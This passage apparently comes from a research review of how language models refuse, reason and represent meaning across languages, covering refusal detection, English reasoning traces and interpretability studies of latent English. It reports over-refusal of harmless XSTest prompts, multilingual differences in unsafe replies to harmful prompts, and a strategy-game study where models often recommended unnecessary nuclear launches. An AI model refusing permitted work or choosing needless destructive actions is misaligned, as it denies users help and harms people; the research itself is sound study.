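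Vij and colleagues attribute some of this to politeness, since a flat "no" can seem rude in French, Korean, Japanese or Farsi. The Farsi team suggests more cautiously that the models picked up such norms from their training data. The report's own examples only partly fit this explanation. One French refusal opens with "Je ne peux pas" ("I cannot"), which is as direct as the English. In the malware example, the model may instead have failed to recognize the request as harmful and answered a vaguer question. Most languages had few annotators, so the contrasts between languages may partly reflect differences between annotators.

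### Why automatic judges miss some refusals

Researchers with thousands of replies rarely read them all. The simplest automatic way to detect refusals is to search for typical phrases such as "I cannot", which works best at the beginning of a reply. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), all 54 replies that began with such a phrase were refusals, but four of the 13 in which the phrase came later were ordinary answers. The check covered only replies that the search had flagged, so it doesn't show how many refusals the search missed.

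On replies to XSTest, a set of 450 English prompts, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a classifier, a model trained to label text, agreed with human annotators 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. We can't infer much from either figure about replies in Farsi, where an English phrase list finds nothing and the refusal may come in the middle of the reply or only be implied.

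The joint test used a general-purpose model as the judge, and this judge had the same weakness. In Farsi it missed refusals, even explicit ones, unless they came at the beginning. On the Japanese prompts it missed 85 of one model's 152 refusals and 74 of the other's 224, but never labelled an ordinary answer as a refusal. Many replies to those prompts were in English, so Japanese phrasing can't explain all the misses. In Swahili, by contrast, the judge counted more refusals overall than the human annotators did, although it missed even the plain refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi".

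The true disagreement may be larger than these figures, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts and may have leaned towards them. Judges do much better when refusals follow a formula. In *SomaliBench Eval*, a native speaker agreed with the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on all 74 replies in a spot check. The refusals were typically short stock messages, and the unclear replies were obviously unclear. The judge declined to classify 34 of the 800 replies because of its own safety training, so the native speaker labelled them.

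Training a refusal detector on the relevant languages seems to help. Azime and colleagues compared an existing multilingual detector with one they trained on African languages. The existing detector scored below 70 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both missed refusals and false alarms, while the new one scored over 90. The new detector can also process longer replies, which may account for some of the difference.

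A judge model can also be less reliable when a reply is in an unexpected language. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, had a judge model grade factual answers. It agreed with human reviewers on 81.5% of answers in the requested language, 74.3% of those in another language and 70.2% of those that mixed languages. The model was judging correctness, so the drop in agreement may be different for refusals.

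A judge that misses more refusals in the user's language than in English can create a false link between refusing and replying in English. Suppose the invented Model Y wrote 30 of its 100 refusals and 30 of its 100 ordinary answers in English, and the rest in Korean. If a judge catches all 30 English refusals but only 35 of the 70 Korean ones, it counts the other 35 as ordinary answers. English then makes up 30 of 65 measured refusals, or 46%, and 30 of 135 measured ordinary answers, or 22%. Model Y appears to use English more often when it refuses, although the true shares are equal. A study that fills in the table with an automatic judge therefore has to check the judge separately on English refusals and on refusals in the user's language.

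## Why a model restates a request in English first

In the exchange about the neighbour's lock, the English reply began by repeating what the user had asked in Korean. The model may have translated the question for itself and left the translation in its reply. Or it may have learned from training to continue foreign text with a translation, to name the request when refusing, or to work through problems in English. The clearest evidence comes from reasoning models, which can switch to English after a small amount of training on English examples.

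### Translating as a way of continuing text

Phrasebooks, language courses and bilingual websites often print a foreign sentence followed by its translation. A base model may therefore treat a Korean instruction as the first half of such a pair. This would explain why the base version of Command R often translated instructions instead of carrying them out.

Marchisio and colleagues steered this base model towards answering without further training by placing examples of requests and answers before the prompt. The examples were in languages other than the one being tested, so they showed how to respond to a request but not which language to use. The share of replies entirely in the prompt's language rose from 86.2% without examples to 94.1% with one and 99.0% with five. Formatting the prompt as a question and answer, without an example, made almost no difference (85.3%). The model could evidently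 write these languages already, and the examples mainly made it clear that an answer should come next.

Instruction tuning teaches models the same thing, so stray translations should be rarer in chat models. The wording of a restatement is also a clue to its origin. A translation of the lock question would be "How can I open my neighbour's lock?", but the reply in the example described what the user was asking, which is closer to how models describe requests in refusals and reasoning traces.

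### Refusals that name the request

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes two parts of the refusals in a safety-tuning dataset: a stock statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and a rationale. Most refusals had both. A rationale can be generic ("Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal") or name the act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"). A model trained on rationales that name the act is likely to restate part of the request whenever it refuses.

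Naming the requested act in a refusal can reduce needless refusals. Kim and Kim trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the form of the refusals. Llama 3.1 8B answered 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, many of which sound harmful, when the rationales named the act, compared with 66% when they were generic. It also complied with slightly more harmful prompts, 5% instead of 2% on one test set. Developers who want fewer needless refusals therefore have a reason to write examples that restate the request.

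This doesn't explain why a reply would open with the restatement, as in "I understand you're curious about ...". Kim and Kim's standard examples put the stock statement first and the explanation after it. They also tried the reverse order, and Llama 3.1 8B then answered 60% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 39% for the standard order. A developer could arrive at refusals that open with an explanation by testing which version works best. Such refusals seem to be uncommon, though, judging by those classified in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*.

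The use of English also needs explaining, because a refusal can name the request in any language. Kim and Kim tested their models on English prompts, so their results can't show why a model would switch to English. If English-only refusal examples were the cause, the model would restate requests in English mainly when it refused them.

### How English examples produce English reasoning

Reasoning models restate requests even when there is nothing to refuse. A reasoning model works through the task in a reasoning trace before it writes its visible answer. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examined s1, a family of reasoning models based on the multilingual Qwen2.5 chat models. s1's developers had trained them on 1,000 worked English solutions to science and mathematics problems, generated by another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

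The researchers compared the models before and after this training on school mathematics problems in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese. The original Qwen models answered in the language of the question, even when the prompt included eight worked solutions in English. After the training, the s1 models wrote their reasoning and final answers mostly in English. Both sets of models had the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain the change, although it may have made English reasoning easy to learn.

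In each of the four languages, at least 92.5% of the sentences in s1's traces were purely English. Most of the remaining sentences quoted a foreign phrase from the question and discussed it in English, a pattern the researchers call "quote-and-think". They attribute it to the training examples, which quote phrases from English problems before interpreting them. The s1 models apparently learned to restate questions from these examples and do the same with foreign ones.

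A model can also switch to English partway through its reasoning. *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (Bajpai, 2025) found that two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output often did this, even though the whole prompt was in another language.

### One trace, step by step

A trace published in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* shows the order of the steps. The request, written in Japanese, is to work out how many rolls of fibre a robe takes in total if it takes two rolls of blue and half as much white.

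The model begins its trace in English with "Okay, let's see". It quotes the Japanese phrase about the white fibre and translates it as "white fibers the half amount", restating only the part of the question that needs interpreting. It then works out that "その" ("that") refers to the blue fibre, so the white fibre is half of two rolls.

In the trace, the model then calculates that half of two is one and that two plus one is three. Before settling on three, it considers a different Japanese wording that would have changed the meaning, and rejects it because the question doesn't use that wording. The researchers take this as evidence that the model was interpreting the Japanese sentence and not just working from an English translation.

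The model writes the visible reply last, predicting each token from both the short Japanese question and the long English trace. The examples used to train s1 had questions, traces and answers in English, so none showed a switch from an English trace to an answer in another language. That may be why s1 usually stayed in English. A developer could teach the switch with examples in which an English trace leads to a Japanese answer.

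The same four steps could produce the reply about the lock. In an invented trace, the model might write in English that the user wants to open a neighbour's lock, that answering could help a burglar and that it should decline. The visible reply could then be "죄송하지만 도와드릴 수 없습니다" ("I'm sorry, but I can't help") or the same sentence in English. Since either reply could follow from the same trace, a reader can't tell from the language of a refusal which language the model reasoned in.

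A chat model without a separate reasoning trace may restate the request in English in its visible reply. If it does this because it has learned to work in English, it should also restate difficult but harmless questions, such as mathematics problems.

### What it costs to reason in the user's language

If English reasoning helps a model, forcing it to reason in another language should lower its accuracy. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested this on six open reasoning models with 370 questions, each in 11 languages. Of these, 250 were school mathematics problems from the MGSM collection. The rest were harder questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of advanced science questions.

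Every prompt specified the language the model should reason in. In a second run, Qi and colleagues also began the trace themselves with a sentence in that language meaning "By request, I will start thinking in [language]." This opening usually kept the trace in the chosen language. The table gives results for the two largest models, as percentages averaged over the languages.

| Model and questions | Trace in requested language, instruction only | Trace in requested language, forced opening | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, forced opening |
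|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, MGSM | 94.0 | 98.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, GPQA | 42.3 | 96.6 | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, AIME | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, MGSM | 83.1 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, GPQA | 32.8 | 94.7 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 32.9 | 95.8 | 44.8 | 29.6 |

Forcing the language reduced accuracy little or not at all on the school problems, but both models gave about a third fewer correct answers on the competition problems.

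Traces that weren't in the requested language weren't always in English. When the DeepSeek model was supposed to reason in Japanese about Japanese AIME questions, software identified 80% of its traces as Chinese and fewer than 1% as English. English and Chinese were the most common languages in its training data, so the model seems to fall back on the languages in which it learned to reason. But this doesn't explain why the results for French and German differed. When the model was instructed to reason in French about French questions, 97% of its traces were in English, but when it was instructed to reason in German about German questions, 96% were in German.

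Qi and colleagues then trained the 7B DeepSeek model on 100 translated solutions per language. After this training, almost all its traces for Thai and Telugu were in the requested language, as were around 80% for Japanese, but its accuracy fell. Increasing the number of solutions to 250 recovered little of the lost accuracy.

These losses don't show that English is a better language for reasoning. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* forced the 14B version of s1 to reason about the same school problems in each of 11 languages. Averaged over all the question languages, the model solved 84.4% of them when reasoning in English, 83.7% in French and 83.2% in German, but only 71.5% in Telugu and 67.3% in Swahili. French and German worked nearly as well as English, even though the model had learned to reason from English examples alone. For Chinese questions, the model did best when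 reasoning in Russian.

The language of the question made an even bigger difference. When reasoning in English, the same model solved 94.4% of the English problems but only 59.6% of the Swahili ones. Reasoning in English evidently can't make up for misunderstanding the question.

The low-resource languages also required more computation. Reasoning in Swahili took about 3.5 times as much as reasoning in French, probably because the model's vocabulary breaks Swahili words into more tokens. A developer who pays for every token therefore has a reason besides accuracy to prefer English traces.

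### Why some models keep returning to English

A model can keep reasoning in English even when its training rewards reasoning in another language. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) tried to teach Qwen-3-8B to reason in Japanese. Jinnai first trained the model on some Japanese examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Part of the reward was for reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 sampled reasoning traces contained any Japanese, and only where the task asked for Japanese output.

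Another version of the model, which had received additional pretraining on Japanese text, was writing 100% of its reasoning traces in Japanese within a few hundred training steps. The two versions probably differed because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes sometimes, and the original Qwen-3-8B so rarely began to reason in Japanese that there was almost nothing to reward. Pretraining therefore affects how easily later training can move a model out of English.

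Jinnai's finished model, CAT-Thinking, reasoned in Japanese even when the question was in English. On most of the English tests of mathematics, science and coding, it stayed competitive with models that reasoned in English, but it fell behind them on several of the Japanese tests. Reasoning in Japanese didn't help with questions about Japanese culture either. On one such test, CAT-Thinking scored 85.8%, compared with 97.9% for the Japanese-pretrained model it was based on. Jinnai suspects that the training data is the cause, because most of the reasoning tasks were in English and covered mathematics, code and logic. The lower scores may therefore come more from a shortage of Japanese training material than from any difficulty of reasoning in Japanese.

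The original Qwen-3-8B produced some Japanese even without this training. On Japanese science questions, 34% of its traces contained at least one character of hiragana, a Japanese syllabary. But an English trace that quoted a phrase from the question would also count, so the share of traces written in Japanese may be much lower.

All these models have at most 32 billion parameters, and most date from 2025. The largest current models may lose less accuracy when they reason in the user's language.

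### Asking for English first

Some developers and researchers make the English step explicit. In *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wang (2024) gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) the instruction "Please think in English and then generate the response in the original language." Across three categories of harmful prompts in Chinese, Russian, Japanese and French, the share of unsafe replies fell from 16.8% to 9.7% with the instruction. The drop was largest in Russian (13.0% to 2.7%) and smallest in Japanese (23.7% to 20.3%).

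When the model was told to restate requests in English first, its replies came to resemble its English refusals. For example, one Chinese prompt told it to state that only violence can solve life's conflicts. The model complied until it was told to restate the request in English, after which it apologised and declined in Chinese, much as it did when asked in English.

The reply contained no English text, so it is unclear whether the model reasoned in English at all. Wang compared the instruction only with prompts that lacked it, so asking the model to think in Chinese, or just to think carefully, might have worked too.

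Other systems translate in a separate step. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests pipelines that translate the question into English, reason and answer in English, and then translate the answer back. For the small and medium-sized models tested, this usually worked better than handling the whole task in the user's language. But the final translation step normally receives only the English answer, so information can be lost.

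One Malay question asked what people usually eat first to break their fast during Ramadan. The English answer was "Dates", which the final step translated as "tarikh", a calendar date, instead of "kurma", the fruit. A Portuguese question asked about the main ingredient of chanfana, a goat meat dish from Portugal. The English reasoning placed the dish in Spain and gave lamb as the answer, and the final step had no way to detect the mistake.

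The first translation can also introduce errors. An automated judge rated only 65% of GPT-4o-mini's English translations of the questions as faithful, compared with 40% for Llama 3.1 8B and 27% for Mistral 7B. When Mazumder and colleagues included the original question, the English question and the reasoning trace in the input to the final step, results improved significantly in 18 of 30 combinations of model and test. On open-ended questions, most of the improvement came from including the original question.

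When a chat model restates a Korean question in English within a single reply, the original question stays in its context throughout. If the model then fails to return to Korean, the reason can't be that it lost the original text.

### When the language of reasoning changes the decision

Working in English can affect what a model decides as well as how accurately it calculates. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the role of adviser to a nuclear-armed country in a strategy game. In the most relevant scenario, the country was already winning and its opponent couldn't retaliate, so a nuclear launch was unnecessary. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Touchent varied the language of the prompt and the language the model was told to reason in, running each combination 30 times. The table shows how often the model chose to launch.

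| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The two English prompts differed only in the language they named for the reasoning, so a poor translation can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%. Changing only the prompt's language from English to Japanese had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. When the English prompt didn't mention reasoning, the model launched in only 40% of runs, so the instruction to reason in English also had an effect.

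Whether English makes a model more reckless seems to depend on the model and the task. Five of the nine models showed no effect of language, and most of those five launched in nearly every run. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese, and 100% in French and Portuguese. In Wang's experiment, asking for English reasoning made replies safer. Jinnai cites work by Ri and colleagues that found reasoning text made no difference to safety judgements. A model that moves to English before deciding on a borderline request might decide differently than it would in Korean.

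Touchent's experiment is less informative about how the reasoning produced the decision. The required answer format put the chosen action before the explanation, so a model that followed it explained a choice it had already written. It may also have reasoned beforehand in text that Touchent couldn't see, possibly in another language.

### What a written restatement reveals

An accurate English restatement is good evidence that the model understood the request, but it can't be how the model first understood it. A chat model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its reply, so by then it already had whatever it needed to write "neighbour's lock". Finding out whether this earlier processing resembled English requires examining the model's intermediate layers.

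The restatement can still influence what comes next. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the forced openings changed both the traces and the accuracy of the answers. But the researchers caution that they did not test whether the models used their traces to reach their answers.

Traces also contain sentences that training has produced for no obvious purpose. CAT-Thinking opened 84.8% of its traces with the Japanese for "Is it permitted to solve this problem?" or a close variant. It did so on every AIME problem, although competition problems don't call for permission. Read literally, the question would suggest a concern about rules, but Jinnai describes it as a by-product of reinforcement learning. An English sentence about what the user wants could be just as much a habit.

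## Whether models work in English internally

When researchers decode the middle layers of a model trained mostly on English, they often find English words, even if the prompt and the reply are both in other languages. The model may be using concepts that its languages share, which lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. Most experiments since 2024 fit this explanation better than the alternative, that the model translates into English and back. Either way, the model can still reply in the user's language.

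### Layers, the residual stream and the logit lens

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Llama 2 has 32, 40 or 80 of them, depending on its size. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smallest Llama 2). Each layer then calculates an update from the vectors of that token and the tokens before it, and adds the update to the token's vector:

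new vector = old vector + update

The residual stream is the running total at each token. Layers add to it without replacing it, so information from an early layer can remain until a later layer uses it.

The model converts a vector into words only after the last layer. It stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies each number in the last layer's output vector by the matching number in the token's vector and adds up the results. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

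The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step early. A researcher takes the vector from, say, layer 20, treats it as if it came from the last layer and reads off the most probable tokens. This works without further training because the vectors have the same number of entries in every layer. If most of the probability goes to tokens of one language, that language is the model's latent language by this measure.

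### From "fleur" to "flower" to "花"

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2. One prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" and an opening quotation mark for the Chinese answer. The last layer of the 7B model correctly predicts "花". In the intermediate layers, however, the most probable token is the English "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

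The same thing happened across 353 prompts that asked for translations from German, French or Russian into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rose sharply and fell again, and the Chinese word overtook it and rose sharply in the last five layers. The results were similar when the model had to fill in a missing Chinese word in a sentence.

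Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases in the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers. Up to layer 40, the lens shows nearly random tokens. From layer 41 to 70, it shows a few probable tokens, mostly English, and from layer 71 on, Chinese tokens dominate.

Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of each vector points towards the stored vectors of the vocabulary. On a scale where a typical token scores 100%, the middle layers scored only about 20%, rising to about 30% at the end. Most of the content of a middle-layer vector therefore has little effect on which word the lens shows. That content may include the context or the language that the answer should be in. For this reason, they suggest that Llama 2's internal common language consists of concepts, not that the model translates into English. They suggest that these concepts are biased towards English because the model saw so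 much English in training.

### Why the lens can't tell translation from shared concepts

An invented calculation shows how a concept can appear to be in English when it isn't. Suppose a vector has only two numbers. The first measures how strongly it expresses the concept of a flower, and the second measures language, negative for English and positive for Chinese. The stored vector for "flower" is (3, −1) and the one for "花" is (2, 1). The English word has the higher first number because the model has seen it more often.

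| Vector in the residual stream | Score for "flower" | Score for "花" | Probability of "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0): concept only | 6 | 4 | 88% |
| (2, −1): concept in English | 7 | 3 | 98% |
| (2, 2): concept in Chinese | 4 | 6 | 12% |

The logit lens decodes both vectors as "flower", even though the first has no language. The second is the vector we would expect if the model had translated "fleur" into English. Later layers could turn either one into "花" by adding to its language number.

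Linguists make a similar distinction between types of bilingual people, and *Don't Trust ChatGPT when your Question is not in English* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models. A subordinate bilingual translates into the dominant language, works out an answer in that language and translates it back. A compound bilingual has one set of meanings for both languages, and a coordinate bilingual has a separate set for each.

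Zhang and colleagues tried to classify ChatGPT from its answers alone. On 50 general-knowledge questions, it scored 96% in English and French, 80% in Japanese and 68% in Chinese. They expected a compound model to do equally well in every language, so they concluded that ChatGPT was a mixture of the coordinate and subordinate types. But a model with shared concepts could do worse in Chinese if it had learned the links between Chinese words and those concepts less well. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to change the model's internal vectors and see how its answers change.

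### Changing the language and the concept separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another. Llama 2 7B was prompted to translate the German word for "book" into Italian in one run, and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the other. They copied the vector at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second run, one layer at a time, and recorded the answer.

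| Layer at which they copied the vector | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying the vector in an early layer had no effect. Copying it in layers 12 to 16 changed the language of the answer but not the meaning, so the vector already specified Italian but didn't yet contain the concept of a book. From layer 17 the vector contained both, which means the model determined the output language before it retrieved the concept.

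This order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when they studied how multilingual models recall facts.

In a second experiment, they ran prompts containing the German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words for the same concept, and averaged the vectors at the end of those words. They then inserted the average in place of the French word in the second run. The model produced the right Chinese word with a higher probability than it did with a vector from a single language. If every pair of languages had its own translation procedure, the mixture should have made the translation worse. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages didn't bring this improvement. Mixing languages also helped in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained to be multilingual.

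The averaging experiment is strong evidence against separate procedures for each pair of languages, but weaker evidence against translation through English. If the model had already translated all five words into the English "book", the average of their vectors would also represent "book", and the experiment would have worked just as well.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable concept. They could then trace how features influence each other and check these findings by changing the same features in the original model.

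Researchers gave a model a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for "small" and for "opposite" led to features for "large". Other features tracked the language of the prompt and pushed the model towards the word for "large" in that language. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the process, 20 were active in all three languages.

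Lindsey and colleagues then replaced each ingredient in turn:

- When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- When they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the prompt.
- When they replaced the features that track the language, it gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

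In the first two cases, the new features came from an English prompt, but the model still answered correctly in French and Chinese. To get a synonym, the researchers had to make the new features several times stronger than normal. This makes the test less natural, but the strength required was about the same in all three languages.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested longer texts by comparing paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations. A paragraph and its translation often activated the same features in the middle layers. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, most clearly between languages with different scripts. If this trend continues, the largest current models should rely on shared features even more, but the comparison covers only two models.

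### How English remains special

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the strongest case for English-centred processing. They applied the logit lens to whole sentences that four models wrote in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether each word's English equivalent had appeared in the model's layers. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not.

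This difference between nouns or verbs and grammatical words was fairly general, and especially clear in Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model writes a complete English sentence internally and then translates it, because that sentence would also contain articles and prepositions.

The share of words whose English equivalent appeared in the layers also varied between models. For Mandarin it was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, the most of the four. Training data doesn't fully explain the differences, because Mixtral showed more English than Llama 3.1 even in French and German, which are well represented in the training data of both. Schut and colleagues suggest that model size may also matter.

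They also tried to make the models write about a chosen topic by adding a vector for that topic to the residual stream, a technique called steering. Vectors calculated from English sentences worked better than those calculated from sentences in the output language. If the models' concepts were completely neutral between languages, the language of those sentences shouldn't matter. But the English vectors may have worked better because the models are best at English and represent its words more precisely.

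In a similar test, English had no such advantage. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 3 towards positive or negative statements in Spanish and Chinese. Vectors from the English words "Good" and "Bad" worked about as well as vectors from the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words. The two tests measured different things, since Schut and colleagues counted a success only if a particular word appeared in the sentence.

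Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for "large" that are shared across languages had a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. To produce a French or Chinese word, the model relied more on additional features for saying that word in that language. The researchers describe this as "a multilingual representation in which English is the default output".

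English's advantage is therefore in the step from concept to word, which doesn't require the concept itself to be English. Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites Wendler, Schut, Lindsey and their colleagues together as evidence of an internal "English-thinking" phenomenon. It credits Lindsey and colleagues with finding that English is the default internal representation, but they called it the default output.

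Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The substitute model also doesn't reproduce the original perfectly. The experiments on the original model make the account of "small" and "large" credible, but they don't show how often the model works this way.

### Models that lean towards other languages

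If the lean towards English comes from the training text, a model trained mainly on another language should lean towards that language, and researchers have found roughly this. Wu and colleagues compared English-dominated Llama models with Baichuan-2, trained mainly on Chinese, and BLOOM, trained on a fairly balanced mixture of languages. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 with two models made for Japanese: Swallow, a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining, mostly on Japanese, and LLM-jp, trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

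| Model | Training text | Latent language according to the logit lens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | About 90% English | English | Zhong and colleagues |
| Baichuan-2 | Mainly Chinese | Chinese, even for English text | Wu and colleagues |
| Swallow | Llama 2's text, then 90% Japanese | English and Japanese | Zhong and colleagues |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Mostly Japanese for Japanese tasks | Zhong and colleagues |
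| BLOOM | Fairly balanced | None clearly dominant | Wu and colleagues |

LLM-jp's latent language depended on the task. In its middle layers, Japanese was more probable than English when the model had to produce a Chinese word, but less probable when it had to produce a French one. Zhong and colleagues infer that a model with two strong languages uses the one closer to the language of the answer. Swallow mostly fit this pattern too, except when translating between French and Chinese.

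BLOOM provides the best evidence on whether shared concepts need a dominant language. In BLOOM's middle layers, the logit lens mostly showed symbols without a clear meaning. Yet the model's vectors for an English sentence and its Chinese translation were more similar than its vectors for unrelated sentences, especially there. The model evidently represented the two sentences similarly without putting either into recognizable English or Chinese.

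Wu and colleagues also found English words where there was no foreign language to translate. After a comma in a list of values in a Python program, the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured the word "and", as if the list were an English sentence.

Such English words can reflect processing that affects the answer. In one test, the models had to complete sums like "4=1+3" from prompts containing only digits and symbols. Wu and colleagues shifted the internal vector by the difference between the English words for two neighbouring numbers, to make the model write "2" instead of "3". At the strongest settings, the model did this in over 90% of cases and then added "+1" to make the sum correct.

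A model's dominant language may also influence which culture's facts it draws on. Zhong and colleagues asked the models in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan (the correct answer is April). On questions of this kind, the middle layers at first favoured answers from the culture of the latent language, and later layers moved towards the answer that suited the language of the question. The set of questions was small, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. It suggests that the latent language could affect what a model writes even when the reply is in the right language.

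### Different methods, different latent languages

The logit lens assumes that a vector from a middle layer has the same format as one from the last layer. If the format changes between layers, the lens can show meaningless tokens or a misleading language. A variant called the tuned lens corrects for this by learning an adjustment for each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because, if a model passes through English on the way to Chinese, the adjustment could learn to turn the English stage into Chinese.

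Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much the results depend on the method, using up to 12 models with seven to nine billion parameters and up to 27 languages. Besides the two lenses, they used a method that doesn't convert vectors into words. It records where a layer's vectors usually lie for each language the model reads, then calculates which language's region a new vector falls into.

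The study applied all three methods to exam-style questions in ten languages other than English. In the later layers, the logit lens assigned more probability to English than the other two methods did, which favoured the language of the question. The gap was especially clear in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1. All three methods showed little English in Apertus, a Swiss model and the most multilingual of those tested. With the third method, Apertus's vectors were sometimes closest to a language that was neither English nor the language of the question.

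Whether a model is found to have English as its latent language therefore depends partly on the measuring tool. Bayazit and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth to check the methods against, since nobody can observe a model's latent language directly. Latent language may also not be a single property. A vector can lie in the region typical of Turkish text and still give its highest score to an English word, as the vector without any language did in the invented calculation.

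The differences between models seem more reliable than the absolute figures. On translation tasks that did not involve English, Llama 2 gave English words a substantial probability, Aya 23 gave them a lower one, and Apertus the lowest. This agrees with Schut and colleagues, who found less English in Aya 23 than in the other three models they studied.

Other evidence shows that the middle layers retain information about the user's language. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament through Llama 3.2 1B, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French. They calculated an average vector for each language and checked which average each sentence was closest to. In the first, eighth and last of the model's 16 layers, 98% to 99% of the sentences were closest to the average of their own language.

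Martins and Dunn see this as a challenge to a strictly language-neutral middle, but it is compatible with shared concepts. Averaging over many sentences cancels out most of their content, so a small but consistent difference between languages is enough to sort nearly all sentences correctly by language. A model that works with shared concepts also has to represent the reply language somewhere, and the middle layers of the residual stream are an obvious place. *LangFIR* (2026) cites a study by Gurgurov and colleagues that found language-specific structure mainly in later layers. Both results can be true if the later layers contain more of this information and the middle layers still contain enough to identify the language.

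### The limits of one-word tasks

Most of these experiments ask for a single word, because a researcher can then list the correct answer in every language and add up the probabilities. The words tested therefore tend to be common nouns with close equivalents in other languages. Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't test words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, for which English has no single word.

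One-word tasks are also sensitive to how the vocabulary divides words into tokens. All of Wendler and colleagues' Chinese words were single tokens in Llama 2, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones. When the task was to repeat a word, English usually appeared first, but the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the detour through English is shorter when the model has a token for the whole word. Some of the apparent lean towards English may therefore come from the vocabulary. Zhong and colleagues partly avoided this problem by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a word.

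The prompts usually make the language of the answer obvious as well. After four pairs of French and Chinese words, only a Chinese word fits. A user who asks in Korean how to open a neighbour's lock gives a less explicit cue, and the reply can run to hundreds of words. The one-word experiments don't show what determines whether such a reply starts in Korean or English, or whether refusing the request affects this.

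The range of models studied is another limitation. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they are all open models, because researchers need access to the internal vectors, and most date from 2023 and 2024. There is no direct evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### Why a lean towards English doesn't explain an English reply

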